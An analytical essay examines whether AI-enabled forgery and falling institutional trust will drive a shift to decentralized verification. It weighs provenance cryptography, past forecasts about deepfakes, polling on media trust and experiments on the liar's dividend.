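# Would AI-driven loss of trust push society toward decentralized verification?

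## What is being claimed, and what makes verification decentralized?

Verification means checking where a record came from, who is behind it, or whether its content is true. Readers, voters and customers have mostly left this to newsrooms, courts, banks and public offices. This worked partly because convincing forgeries took skill and money to make. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has removed most of the need for either.

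Some investors and technologists expect AI to make people lose trust in institutions and move to decentralized verification, meaning checks that no single authority controls. *AI needs crypto*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm with money in the field, argues that one actor can now cheaply appear as thousands of accounts, customers or voters, and that any company that issues identities can also revoke them. It concludes that blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain without a common owner, are "the missing layer" of the internet. A Milken Institute article makes a similar case for video and images, arguing that a public blockchain needs no privileged decision-maker to rule on what is valid.

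Suppose an unfamiliar account posts a video of a city's mayor taking an envelope of cash from a property developer in a restaurant. The mayor calls it a deepfake. A resident who wants to know whether the video is real can wait for the city newspaper, whose reporters will call the developer and visit the restaurant. The resident can also look for a signed record from the camera, read what volunteer raters on the platform have concluded, or ask a chatbot.

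### A chain of five links

The prediction is really five predictions in a row:

1. AI makes forgery cheap.
2. People doubt what they see and hear more than they used to.
3. The doubt reaches the institutions behind the material.
4. People who doubt go looking for verification.
5. The kind of verification that wins is decentralized.

The claim that forgery is now easy is the best supported. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, describes forgery getting easier while checking, already slow, is likely to get slower. This is because the website, document or telephone voice that a reporter once checked against may now be fabricated too. The mayor's video might take a forger an evening to make and the newspaper a week to check.

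None of that necessarily makes people doubt more. Residents who already dislike the mayor may believe the clip as readily as they would have ten years ago. If doubt does grow, residents may distrust only videos from strangers and still trust the newspaper and the courts. They may also lose faith in both city hall and the newspaper but check nothing, because checking takes an afternoon. Those who do check may rely on the newspaper, so verification would increase without becoming decentralized.

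If the first link is certain and each of the other four has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole chain has about a 41% chance of holding. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows why good evidence of cheap forgery does little to establish the full argument.

Decentralized verification could also spread for reasons other than loss of trust. Schellmann and colleagues note that platforms brought in crowd checking after cutting ties with professional fact-checkers. A company might do that to save money or avoid political trouble, so growth in such systems supports the causal chain only if users' doubt drove it.

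### Distrust of a video, distrust of an institution

"Loss of trust" can describe several different events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, a property of the person or organization being trusted. Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X," so a resident may trust the newspaper to report football scores but not to investigate its biggest advertiser. If the newspaper has buried stories for that advertiser, a fall in trust just means residents have become better informed.

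What people tell pollsters about their trust can differ from how they act. The philosopher O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that there was good evidence that the British said they trusted less, but much poorer evidence that they did trust less. People who seriously distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water, yet nearly everyone kept drinking from the tap. The lecture predates generative AI, so it cannot settle what has happened since, but the same test can be applied to where the resident goes first when the clip appears. O'Neill conceded that the test works only where people have a choice, so it cannot measure trust in the city's courts, which nobody can opt out of.

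Doubt about video could strengthen trust in institutions, which would reverse the prediction. Someone who no longer believes clips from strangers has a new reason to care who published them, which favors newspapers. *AI-Generated Content in Cross-Domain Applications* (2025), a survey of research, gives reason to expect the opposite. Audiences who meet AI-made misinformation may come to doubt a whole outlet, even one whose reporting is mostly accurate, and the suspicion can spread to material that humans wrote. Schellmann and colleagues think the result could be either a world of rumor or one in which a smaller set of trusted producers remains. They add that institutional trust still works as a mechanism, but that it now benefits different people as audiences turn to figures outside the traditional media.

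### Origin, identity and truth

A resident who does investigate has three things to check: the origin of the file, the identity of the people involved, and the truth of the claim. Checking one seldom settles the others. For example, the footage might be genuine, but the envelope might hold the deposit on a flat that the mayor is selling. Or the footage might be an AI reconstruction of a bribe that did take place.

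Schellmann and colleagues describe a real case involving a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school. Proof that a camera took the picture would not establish that the missile was Iranian, so reporters at The New York Times had to consult experts. Verifying identity is a separate problem. The figure at the table may not be the mayor, and the person who posted the video may not be the waiter the account describes. When a reporter calls the waiter to ask, there is often no reliable way to confirm that a human is on the line.

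Technical tools can verify only some of these claims. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which maintains the main industry standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, tells users that provenance alone cannot establish whether content is true. Detection software, which looks for traces of AI generation in a file, can estimate whether a video is synthetic but usually cannot identify who made it, according to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026). The experts surveyed in *The Verification Crisis* (2026) wanted tools that show where an item came from and whether a human made it, rather than AI as an "arbiter of truth."

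That is a sensible goal for engineers, but the resident wants to know whether the mayor is corrupt, and even a perfect record of a file's origin wouldn't settle that. Decentralized systems might become the main way to check files while newspapers and courts still decide what happened.

### From a hash to a trust anchor

The signed camera record relies on four ideas from cryptography. One is the hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the example in IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function*, produces 256 bits whether the input is one byte or several gigabytes, and changing a single bit of the input produces a very different result. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible results, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so in practice nobody can find a second video with the same hash as the first. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not who made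 them or whether they are genuine, since a forged file can be hashed too.

A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a signer. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The camera computes the hash of the mayor's video and uses its private key to turn that hash into a signature. A checker later computes the hash of the resident's copy and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If someone has altered one frame, the test fails. According to MDN's *Digital signature*, a reference page for web developers, the scheme depends on the owner having kept the private key safe and the checker having the right public key. An attacker who gets the checker to accept a false public key can pose as the camera.

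Certificates deal with that second danger. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device, and the body that issues it is a certificate authority. Before an authority certifies a website, for instance, it confirms that the applicant controls the site's address. But the certificate is itself signed, so the checker needs the authority's public key, and a higher authority may have to vouch for that key. The chain ends at a trust anchor, which NIST's *trust anchor*, a glossary page from the US standards agency, describes as an authority "for which trust is assumed". Browser and phone makers often build the anchor's key into their products.

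O'Neill reached the same conclusion without appealing to cryptography: elaborate safeguards against betrayal must themselves ultimately rest on trust. For the resident, a valid record on the mayor's video would mean that the file has not changed since a device with an accepted certificate signed it. The record would not show who chose which certificates to accept. If the witness used an old phone that signs nothing, there is no record to check, and the mayor can call the video fake at almost no risk. The benefit a guilty person gains by calling genuine evidence fake is usually called the liar's dividend.

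### Four questions about control

Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, a paper for engineers who design internet protocols, calls a function centralized when one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or extract rent from its use. Decentralization in this account is a matter of degree, and people can differ in good faith over how much is enough. Four questions help to locate a system on the scale:

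- Who may issue a credential or judgment?
- Who may revoke it?
- Who settles disputes?
- Can users leave and keep their records?

Verification is centralized when one body controls issuing, revoking and disputes, and users have nowhere else to take their records. It is federated when several bodies share those powers under common rules and users can move between them. It is decentralized when no body can exclude or overrule the rest. *TRUST* (2026), a design for auditing AI services, describes a fully decentralized system: anyone may audit, anyone may inspect the results, and nobody can censor the network or shut it down. The methods for checking the mayor's video fall well short of that, each in a different way.

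| Checker | Who issues? | Who revokes? | Who settles disputes? | Can users leave with their records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City newspaper | Its editors | Its editors, by correction | Its editors, and sometimes a court | Yes, readers can switch papers and keep old copies |
| Signed camera record | The camera maker, under an authority's certificate | The authority, or whoever keeps the list of accepted authorities | Whoever keeps the list | Partly: the record travels with the file, but the next checker must accept the same anchor |
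| Crowd of raters | Volunteers, through a formula the platform runs | Volunteers, as ratings shift, or the platform | The platform | No, notes and ratings stay tied to the platform |
| Chatbot | The company that runs it | The company, by changing the model | The company | Rivals are easy to reach, but the answer may come with no record worth taking |

Thousands of people may rate notes on the mayor's video, but one company runs the formula that turns their ratings into a verdict. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, admires Community Notes, the crowd-checking system on X. However, Blockworks' *Vitalik Buterin offers rosy views on Twitter’s Community Notes* quotes his reservation that users who disagree with the system can't view the same content under a different algorithm.

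The answers to the four questions can depend on whether we ask them about a single checker or the whole field of checkers. A newspaper editor has the final say over what the paper publishes but can't stop a rival from publishing the opposite. A free press as a whole is therefore less centralized than some of the technology that people propose to replace it.

Formally open systems can also be centralized in practice. Anyone may run a mail server because email is federated, but Nottingham points out that a small provider has little recourse when a large one decides its messages are junk. Systems that count participants are vulnerable to the Sybil attack, in which one party gains influence by posing as many. The mayor's staff, for example, could try to outvote the city by inventing a few hundred residents. Blockchains defend against this by making each participant spend or stake something of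 value. But somebody must still coordinate their design and shared software, and attempts to decentralize often just move the central point elsewhere. A blockchain also wouldn't help the resident much. A hash on a public blockchain can show that the video existed by a certain date, but a forger can register a fake just as easily.

### What could win instead

People could respond to a loss of trust in several ways other than decentralized verification, and each would produce different evidence. If they fall back on known brands, audiences should gather around fewer publishers, and people would wait for the newspaper's report before deciding what to believe. Signed provenance might strengthen this habit. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends it first for official announcements, election information and high-reach news, much of which comes from established institutions.

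Under a state-run scheme, a public office would be the trust anchor. For example, the mayor's own staff could keep a city's official register of authentic footage of the mayor. The Bulwark opinion piece *Only the Blockchain Can Save Us from Deepfakes* treats deference to autocrats as the danger that decentralization could avert. A real loss of trust could lead to such deference.

Platforms can take control of verification without anyone's agreement because the company that hosts a video decides whether to label it, demote it or leave it alone. Schellmann and colleagues regard such moves as mostly defensive, driven by advertisers and the threat of regulation. We would recognize this outcome if users saw a platform's verdict without having chosen a checker.

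AI checkers are the most convenient rival. *Don't Guess, Escalate* (2025) proposes a careful version, in which forensic agents combine provenance records, watermarks and detectors and then explain their results. An ordinary chatbot is cruder. Schellmann and colleagues worry that it can reduce careful checking to an unsourced assertion, so the resident could not tell whether the answer was based on the newspaper's week of work or on nothing. In either case, whoever runs the model would have control.

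The last possibility is that people stop checking and believe the video if they dislike the mayor. Researchers could easily mistake this for the predicted outcome, because surveys would still show the rise in distrust that the first three links require. They could tell the two apart only with data on what people do after they doubt, such as which sources they open and which tools they use.

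## Who predicted a collapse of trust, and how have the predictions fared?

Warzel (2018), in *He Predicted The 2016 Fake News Crisis*, interviewed the technologist Aviv Ovadya years before ChatGPT. Ovadya used the term "reality apathy" for what happens when people who meet a constant stream of fakes give up trying to tell what is real. He was one of several people who forecast a collapse of trust in these years, and others have forecast what will replace that trust.

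### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

Ovadya began raising the alarm in mid-2016 and gave a talk titled "Infocalypse" to San Francisco technologists a few weeks before that year's US election. In *What's Worse Than Fake News?*, Ovadya (2018) predicted a catastrophic failure of the marketplace of ideas unless governments, companies and civil society invested heavily in preventing it. In the interview, Ovadya gave a time frame of about two decades. Nobody has said how we would recognize such a failure, and if none occurs, Ovadya could credit the efforts to prevent it.

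Ovadya also made a more practical forecast in the essay, that people might very soon need technical infrastructure to prove that a camera had captured a video at a particular time and place, and that platforms and browsers would have to show the result. Engineers have since built such systems, including the C2PA standard. They may still fall short of what Ovadya wanted, because Ovadya warned that merely labeling a forgery would probably not change what people believe.

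Two law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), published a similar warning, *Deepfakes*, in the same month as the interview. They argued that fake video would threaten the trust democracy needs by adding an especially persuasive kind of falsehood and by giving people an excuse to reject true but unwelcome facts. They developed the argument in a law review article, *Deep Fakes*, which they drafted in July 2018 and last revised in December 2019.

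The article predicts that deepfakes will erode trust in public and private institutions, especially where a narrative of distrust already exists. Surveys showed trust in many institutions falling before deepfakes existed, so a further fall would by itself be weak evidence for the prediction.

On elections, the article predicts that well-timed fakes are "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later." Because the prediction has no deadline, no election can refute it. *The Generative AI Paradox* recounts one attempt, made before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which robocalls in the cloned voice of a well-known politician discouraged people from voting. But it is very hard to show how many votes a fake changed.

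The prediction of a liar's dividend has held up better. Chesney and Citron, who coined the term, expected liars to benefit more as the public learned about deepfakes, because calling real evidence fake works only on people who know how convincing fakes can be. Politicians now use this excuse. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump dismissed genuine photographs of the crowd at a Kamala Harris rally as AI fakes. Experiments have tested whether such denials persuade anyone.

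In summer 2017, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technologists, scholars and others whether changes designed to reduce the spread of lies would improve the online information environment over the next ten years. The 1,116 people who answered were almost evenly divided. *The Future of Truth and Misinformation Online* (Anderson and Rainie, 2017) reports that 51% expected no improvement and 49% expected one. Pew had invited more than 8,000 people and encouraged them to pass the link on. Because the resulting sample was not random and about 74% of respondents were based in North America, the survey doesn't show what experts in general believed.

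The written answers are more useful than the split. Some pessimists expected a small group to seek out reliable information, perhaps paying extra for it, and everyone else to face chaos. Jerry Michalski, a futurist, doubted that strong identity checks and public voting would quite solve the problem, and thought that solutions based on real relationships would probably take more than a decade. Some optimists hoped crowdsourcing or blockchains would help. The ten-year period ends in summer 2027, but the two camps may still disagree then because the question included no measure of the "information environment."

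### The 90 percent figure

A popular forecast appears in Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), a report on deepfakes from the EU's police agency, which says that experts estimate "as much as 90%" of online content may be synthetic by 2026. The footnote for this estimate cites only Nina Schick's 2020 book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, not the foresight workshops Europol had held with more than 80 law enforcement experts.

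Others then treated Schick and Europol as two independent sources. Communicate magazine (2022) reported that Europol's work supported Schick's prediction, but Europol had only repeated it. The figure was still circulating in April 2024, when Matt Klein's trends newsletter printed it and a reader objected. In *Sourcing Truth*, Klein (2024) admitted to having thought the figure exaggerated.

It is not clear where Schick got the number. One possible source is Victor Riparbelli, who runs the AI video company Synthesia. In *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon*, Riparbelli (2025) recalls predicting five years earlier that 95% of internet content would be AI-generated by 2025. *Nina Schick*, a profile from the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, says that Schick advises Synthesia and Truepic, a media authentication company. Both forecasters therefore had ties to a company that would benefit from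 a boom in synthetic video, though this does not show that the book's figure came from Riparbelli. Schick was less alarmed than the book's title suggests. 80,000 Hours' podcast page *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media* reports Schick's view that fears of a fake video setting off a nuclear crisis came from hysterical reporting.

The available measurements, which cover written articles, are well below 90%. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, summarizes work by Graphite, a search optimization company that ran AI detectors on 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025. Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if AI had produced more than half of it. The share jumped after ChatGPT's launch, then growth slowed after a peak in November 2024. Graphite's headline figure was 52%, and it got 50% when it repeated the study in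 early 2026 with three detectors instead of two. (The same summary at one point gives Europol's estimate as 92%.)

A defender of the forecast could point out that articles are only one part of online content, and that nobody has a random sample of all the video, images and messages. Detectors also struggle with text that a person and an AI wrote together, so the 50% figure may be too low. Europol defined synthetic media as anything that AI generates or manipulates, which could include every phone photo that software has sharpened. But a forecast that can be defended in these ways has very little bearing on trust.

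### Supply and demand

Even if the share were 90%, it might not matter much, because people may not read those pages. This is the central point of *Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 article by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier. They argued that plenty of misinformation was already available before generative AI, and most people consumed little of it. Those who consume a lot tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions already, so demand limits consumption and more supply changes little. They thought better fakes would also have little effect, because people who want a falsehood don't insist on high quality. They were skeptical about personalized misinformation too, because they saw only weak evidence that tailoring a political message makes it much more persuasive.

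If they are right, part of the causal chain runs backward: distrust of institutions sends people to misinformation, instead of resulting from it.

A case in *Deep Fakes* supports their point about quality. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that González seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a bullseye target. The fake was poor and the original was easy to find, yet many people believed it.

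Graphite's search data also fit the argument. About half of the sampled articles were AI-generated, but UTS reports that AI-generated articles made up only 14% of those ranking in Google search, and that humans had written 82% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity retrieved. These figures are a weak test of demand because search engines had filtered the articles before any reader chose one, and an AI-written article can still be accurate.

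The demand argument is mainly about people believing false things. It has much less to say about whether people will keep believing true recordings.

### Recordings as evidence

The philosopher Regina Rini took up that problem in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). She argued that the greater danger is to other people's testimony, the source of most of what we know about public life, because recordings help keep it accurate. A video can correct false testimony afterward, such as a mayor's denial of a dinner with a developer. The chance of being recorded also gives people a reason to speak truthfully and carefully in the first place. A mayor who can dismiss any tape loses some of that reason, even if nobody ever makes a fake.

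Don Fallis reached a similar worry by a different route in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021). On this account, a video carries information about an event to the extent that it changes the probability that the event happened. Suppose that 1% of mayors take bribes in restaurants. A guilty mayor has a 20% chance of turning up in a video like the resident's. An innocent one has a 0.2% chance, because fakes are hard to make. After seeing the video, the resident should put the probability of a bribe at about 50%:

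(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.002) ≈ 0.50

If easy forgery raises the innocent mayor's chance to 2%, the same calculation gives about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a genuine video can lose most of its value as evidence even if no fake has fooled the resident.

Joshua Habgood-Coote argued in reply, in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), that such arguments give the technology too much credit. People have manipulated photographs since the early decades of photography, yet photographs still became good evidence. Habgood-Coote argues that much of people's trust in recordings depended on social norms about how to make, edit and circulate them. For example, a press photographer who pastes an extra figure into a picture can expect to lose their job. On this view, purely technical remedies for deepfakes leave much of the problem unaddressed.

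The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2% in the calculation depends on who publishes the video as well as on the software. It would be far lower for a video from a newspaper whose reporters had visited the restaurant than for one from an unfamiliar account. This supports Habgood-Coote, but Rini and Fallis could answer that our norms developed when forgery was difficult and may not work now that it is easy.

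A fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024 partly supports both sides. *The Generative AI Paradox* describes how an employee authorized large transfers after joining what seemed to be a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. Criminals had faked the colleagues using public video and voice recordings. As Rini and Fallis would expect, the employee's habit of trusting familiar faces had been reasonable only while faces were hard to fake. The paper's remedy is closer to Habgood-Coote's. It recommends trusting procedures rather than appearances, for instance by confirming a large transfer through a separate channel.

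### Forecasts of what comes next

Rachel Botsman, who writes about trust and technology, argued in *Who Can You Trust?* (2017) that trust had moved from local communities to institutions and was now becoming "distributed." People who once relied on experts and authorities were turning to strangers they met through networks and platforms. Her examples ranged from Airbnb to blockchains. Millions of people now sleep in strangers' homes, so the forecast describes behavior well. But a company runs the booking site, keeps the reviews, settles disputes and can expel a host, so this is centralized verification under the four control questions. Botsman also worried about who would hold platforms to account.

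Vitalik Buterin's forecast gives an owner less control. In *From Prediction Markets to Info Finance* (2024), Buterin proposed starting from a fact that someone wants to know and designing a market to reveal it, so that traders profit from being right. He expected AI to speed this up over the next decade, partly because AI traders could work on questions too small to interest people. He presented such markets as one answer to disagreement about whom to trust.

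Chesney and Citron had imagined nearly the opposite. If fakes became easy to make and impossible to expose, they thought, companies might sell "immutable authentication trails." A vendor would log a customer's movements, communications and surroundings so that, if a damaging video appeared, it could show the customer had been elsewhere. Employers might require staff to sign up. Chesney and Citron expected the vendor to hold extraordinary power over its clients, even though the name sounds like a blockchain product, and they expected investigators to want access to its database. No such service has become a mass product. They also expected the decay of trust to help authoritarian leaders, because they thought power goes to the most prominent voices once truth becomes a matter of opinion.

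Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made a more modest forecast in a post at the end of December 2025. He expected fingerprinting real media to become more practical than chasing fakes, with camera makers cryptographically signing images at capture. Anyone could check such a signature, although a few large companies would decide which devices count and what viewers see. Some cameras already sign their pictures, but a signature is useless to a viewer if a platform strips it out. *The Verification Crisis* proposes measuring the share of signatures that survive when social media platforms re-encode a file, with a target above 95%.

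The same paper reports a survey of experts, and its abstract states that they favor provenance standards and regulation, but the ratings are less clear. On a scale from 1 (not effective) to 7 (very effective), respondents gave media literacy 4.8, provenance and watermarking 4.2, regulation 4.1, enforcement by platforms 3.5 and detection tools 3.4. There were only 21 respondents, so two of them each changing a rating by one point could close the gap between provenance and regulation. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, highly cited deepfake papers, conference programs and referrals between July and December 2025, and just over half of the respondents were in the EU. People who study deepfakes for a living may also overrate the threat. The survey is therefore weak evidence that signed provenance will prevail.

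The low score for detection matches an older forecast. Hany Farid, a forensics researcher whom Chesney and Citron quoted in 2018, thought that tools that could conclusively tell real from fake were decades away.

*The Generative AI Paradox* makes the bleakest of the recent forecasts, that societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. Fallis's calculation shows why this could be rational. If innocent mayors appeared in bribery videos as often as guilty ones, the resident should ignore the videos. *The Generative AI Paradox* offers no new data, but it predicts that people will rely more on authenticated channels for critical information, corrections will take longer, institutions will spend more on verification, and people will more often claim that real evidence is fake. Greater reliance on authenticated channels fits poorly with the forecast that societies may discount all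 digital evidence, because people who use these channels still accept some of it. It would also favor the election offices, newsrooms and banks that run them.

Those who forecast a collapse of trust mostly expected it to lead to something other than decentralized verification. Ovadya wanted authenticity stamps in platforms and browsers, and Chesney and Citron feared that a powerful vendor would emerge. Hopes for crowds and blockchains came largely from other people, including the optimists in Pew's canvass.

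### The score in December 2026

A forecast is borne out if what it predicted has happened, and not borne out if its deadline has passed without that happening or if measurements contradict it. Any other forecast is untestable so far.

| Forecast | Verdict | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace of ideas fails (Ovadya) | Untestable so far | An agreed measure of failure, applied by about 2038 |
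| People build systems to prove when and where a camera captured a video (Ovadya) | Borne out | Such systems exist, though few viewers may use them |
| Deepfakes erode trust in institutions (Chesney and Citron) | Untestable so far | Whether people who see deepfakes lose trust faster than similar people who don't |
| A fake tips an election (*Deep Fakes*) | Untestable so far | A fake that moves more votes than the winning margin |
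| Liars dismiss genuine recordings as fake (*Deep Fakes*) | Borne out | Public figures have done it |
| Alibi services become popular if nobody can reliably expose fakes (Chesney and Citron) | Untestable so far | Mass adoption, which has not happened yet |
| The information environment fails to improve by 2027 (51% of Pew's respondents) | Untestable so far | A measure that both camps accept |
| 90% of online content is synthetic by 2026 (Schick, through Europol) | Not borne out for articles | Random samples, which put the share near 50% |
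| Recordings lose their value as evidence (Rini, Fallis) | Untestable so far | Whether doubt spreads from strangers' clips to those of publishers with good records |
| Demand limits the effect of AI misinformation (Simon, Altay and Mercier) | Untestable so far, though search data fit | The share of what people actually read and watch that is false and AI-made |
| Trust becomes distributed (Botsman) | Borne out for behavior, not for control | Who can expel users and settle disputes |
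| Markets become a common way to establish facts (Buterin) | Untestable so far | Routine use outside trading by about 2034 |
| Cameras sign genuine media at capture (Mosseri) | Untestable so far | The share of widely seen media that arrives with a valid signature |
| Societies discount digital evidence altogether (*The Generative AI Paradox*) | Untestable so far | Courts, insurers and newsrooms rejecting even authenticated video |

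## Is trust falling, and is AI the cause?

Gallup, a polling company, has one of the longest records of trust in an institution, the American news media. It asks people how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" fell from 68% in 1972 to 28% by September 2025, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025).

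### A long fall and a small rebound

Much of the fall in media trust came early. In the 1970s, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the media, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S* (2025). The next reading, in 1997, was 53%, so it is unclear whether the drop was sudden or gradual. Trust stayed just above 50% for a few years, fell to 44% in 2004 and has not reached a majority since. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* notes that it first fell to 32% in 2016, the year of a bitter presidential campaign. It rose to 45% in 2018, then fell to 40% in 2020, 32% in 2023 and 31% in 2024.

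In the latest reading, Americans' trust in the media rose from 28% to 33% in a year, according to Fischer (2026) in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the rise to a sharp increase among Republicans. Fischer reports that Republicans' trust went from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' slipped from 51% to 50%. If about 30% of the sample were Republicans, their change alone would account for about four of the five points.

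Gallup usually interviews around 1,000 people, so part of a five-point change could be chance. But a larger survey from the same month also found a rise. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) covers 5,193 adults. It reports that 62% had at least some trust in information from national news organizations, up from 56% a year earlier. Trust in local news rose from 70% to 75%.

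Gallup finds that a third of Americans trust the media, while Pew finds that nearly two thirds do, because they ask different questions. Gallup asks about the mass media as a whole. Pew asks about the information people get from news organizations and counts "some trust" as trust. Neither percentage means much by itself, so each poll's trend over time is a better guide.

The evidence from outside the United States is gloomier. The *Digital News Report 2026*, an annual survey from the Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford, covers 48 markets and puts trust in news at 37%, the lowest since 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the markets, and 62% of respondents said they were concerned about false news. Trust in the most used news brands held up better than trust in news overall.

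The result for individual brands is directly relevant to the third link of the prediction, that doubt reaches the institutions behind the material. Someone who trusts "the news" less but trusts their own newspaper about as much as before still trusts the institution they would turn to when they see a strange video.

### How the average can fall while every source keeps its reputation

Average trust can drop even if nobody changes their mind about any source. Suppose that 70% of a city's residents trust the newspaper and 30% trust a video app, whether or not they use them. Suppose also that when a pollster asks about "the news," each resident thinks of the source they use most. At first 80% of residents mainly use the newspaper and 20% the app, so average trust is:

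0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

Five years later half of the residents mainly use the app:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

Average trust in the news has fallen by 12 points, although people trust each of the two sources as much as before. Even if trust in each source had risen by five points, the average would still have fallen, to 55%. A headline about collapsing trust would correctly describe the average but wrongly suggest that people trust the newspaper less.

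Trust figures for a single brand can mislead in the opposite direction if a survey asks only its users. Suppose a small sample includes 80 readers of the newspaper, and 56 of them (70%) trust it. Thirty then leave for the app. Doubters are more likely to leave, so only 15 of those 30 had trusted the paper. Of the 50 who remain, 41 (82%) trust it. The paper's trust figure has risen by 12 percentage points without anyone coming to trust it more.

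The composition effect should be stronger in surveys that ask about "most news", because that wording prompts people to think of whatever they now read and watch. Gallup's question names newspapers, television and radio, so the answers do not automatically change when audiences move to podcasts and video apps. The composition effect is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the international decline and a weaker one for Gallup's. If it does explain part of the decline, the cause is the spread of phones and social platforms, which began well before generative AI.

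### Has trust fallen since generative AI arrived?

If generative AI were driving trust down, trust should have started falling, or fallen faster, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Pew asked its question three months before the launch.

| Percentage with at least some trust in information from | February 2016 | August 2022 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National news organizations, all adults | 76 | 61 | 62 |
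| National news organizations, Republicans | 70 | 42 | 50 |
| National news organizations, Democrats | 83 | 77 | 73 |
| Local news organizations, all adults | 82 | 71 | 75 |
| Social media sites, all adults | 34 | 33 | 38 |

(Each party's figures include independents who lean toward it. Pew has changed the wording over the years, and its 2016 figure for social media covers internet users only.)

In Pew's series, trust in national news organizations fell 15 points before ChatGPT launched and has risen one point since. Gallup's series is similar, with trust at 32% in September 2023, its first reading after the launch, and 33% three years later. The end point matters, because Pew's series would show a five-point loss since the launch if it stopped in September 2025. But trust rose between then and September 2026, while AI became far more capable.

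Trust in information from social media is five points higher than before ChatGPT, which is even harder to reconcile with the prediction. Strangers' clips circulate mainly on these sites, so if easily made fakes were destroying trust, they should have done the most damage there. People may well have become warier of particular kinds of video without trusting the sites less, which Pew's question would not measure, but that would also mean the doubt had not spread very far.

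Age is a rough proxy for exposure to synthetic media, since younger Americans use social media for news more than older ones do and so probably see more of it. Younger Americans also trust the mass media less. In Gallup's combined data for 2023 to 2025, 43% of people aged 65 and over trusted it, compared with at most 28% in any younger group. But that gap has been widening for a decade or more, and in the early 2000s trust was just above 50% in every age group. Over the past year, according to Pew Research Center, trust in national news rose at least as much among adults under 30 (from 51% to 60%) as among those aged 65 and over (from 62% to 70%).

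Partisanship fits the timing of the American changes much better than AI does. Between September 2024 and March 2025, as Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the share of Republicans who trusted national news rose from 40% to 53%. By September 2025 it had fallen to 44%, while the share of Democrats had fallen from 81% in March to 69%. Members of both parties had access to the same AI tools throughout. Gallup dates one of its sharpest drops to the 2016 campaign, and Fischer traces a record gap between the parties to Trump's election that year.

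Swings this fast also raise doubts about what the surveys measure. The share of Republicans who told Gallup that they trusted the media nearly tripled in twelve months. Their reading habits and the quality of reporting probably didn't change that much, and some respondents may use the question to show support for their side. O'Neill's distinction between saying that one trusts and acting on it applies here too.

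Partisanship can't fully explain the decline either. In Pew's survey, both parties lost trust in national and local news between March and September 2025, and both regained some of it in the following year. Something affected both parties, but AI is a poor candidate because it kept improving while trust partly recovered.

Differences between countries also suggest that AI alone does not explain falling trust. The leading AI models are available in most of the 48 markets in the *Digital News Report*, yet trust did not fall in 19 of them. AI might still affect trust more in some countries, such as those where people already distrust the press or where parties use fakes in campaigns. To test that, researchers would have to compare how much synthetic news people in each country see with how much trust changed there.

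AI may still have lowered trust slightly. Trust might have risen further without it, and no survey can show how Americans would have answered if ChatGPT had never launched. But the American data show no effect large enough to push society toward new kinds of verification, and an effect that large should be visible by now.

### Does it pay to call a real video fake?

Experiments can detect effects that a trend would hide, because random assignment makes the groups alike in everything except what the researchers show them. Some experiments have tested the liar's dividend. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel say that Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran the only earlier series. The two teams reached different conclusions about video.

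The earlier team ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The scandals involved four politicians, two from each party and none still active. Most participants read about the scandal, but in two of the experiments some watched the video while others read a transcript. The politician then either stayed silent or called the story fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this lie, one stressing that nobody can tell what is real anymore and the other blaming political opponents. Afterward participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

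When the scandal was reported in writing, the lie raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations if it stressed uncertainty and by 0.21 if it blamed opponents. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and political psychologists would call 0.2 a medium effect.) In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal but saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one of the lies. Support rose even among members of the other party.

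The lie mostly failed against video. Two experiments tested both versions of it, and support did not clearly rise in three of the four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% in February 2021 to 8%. Chesney and Citron would expect the lie to work better as awareness grows. But the later experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, and a single positive result out of four could be luck.

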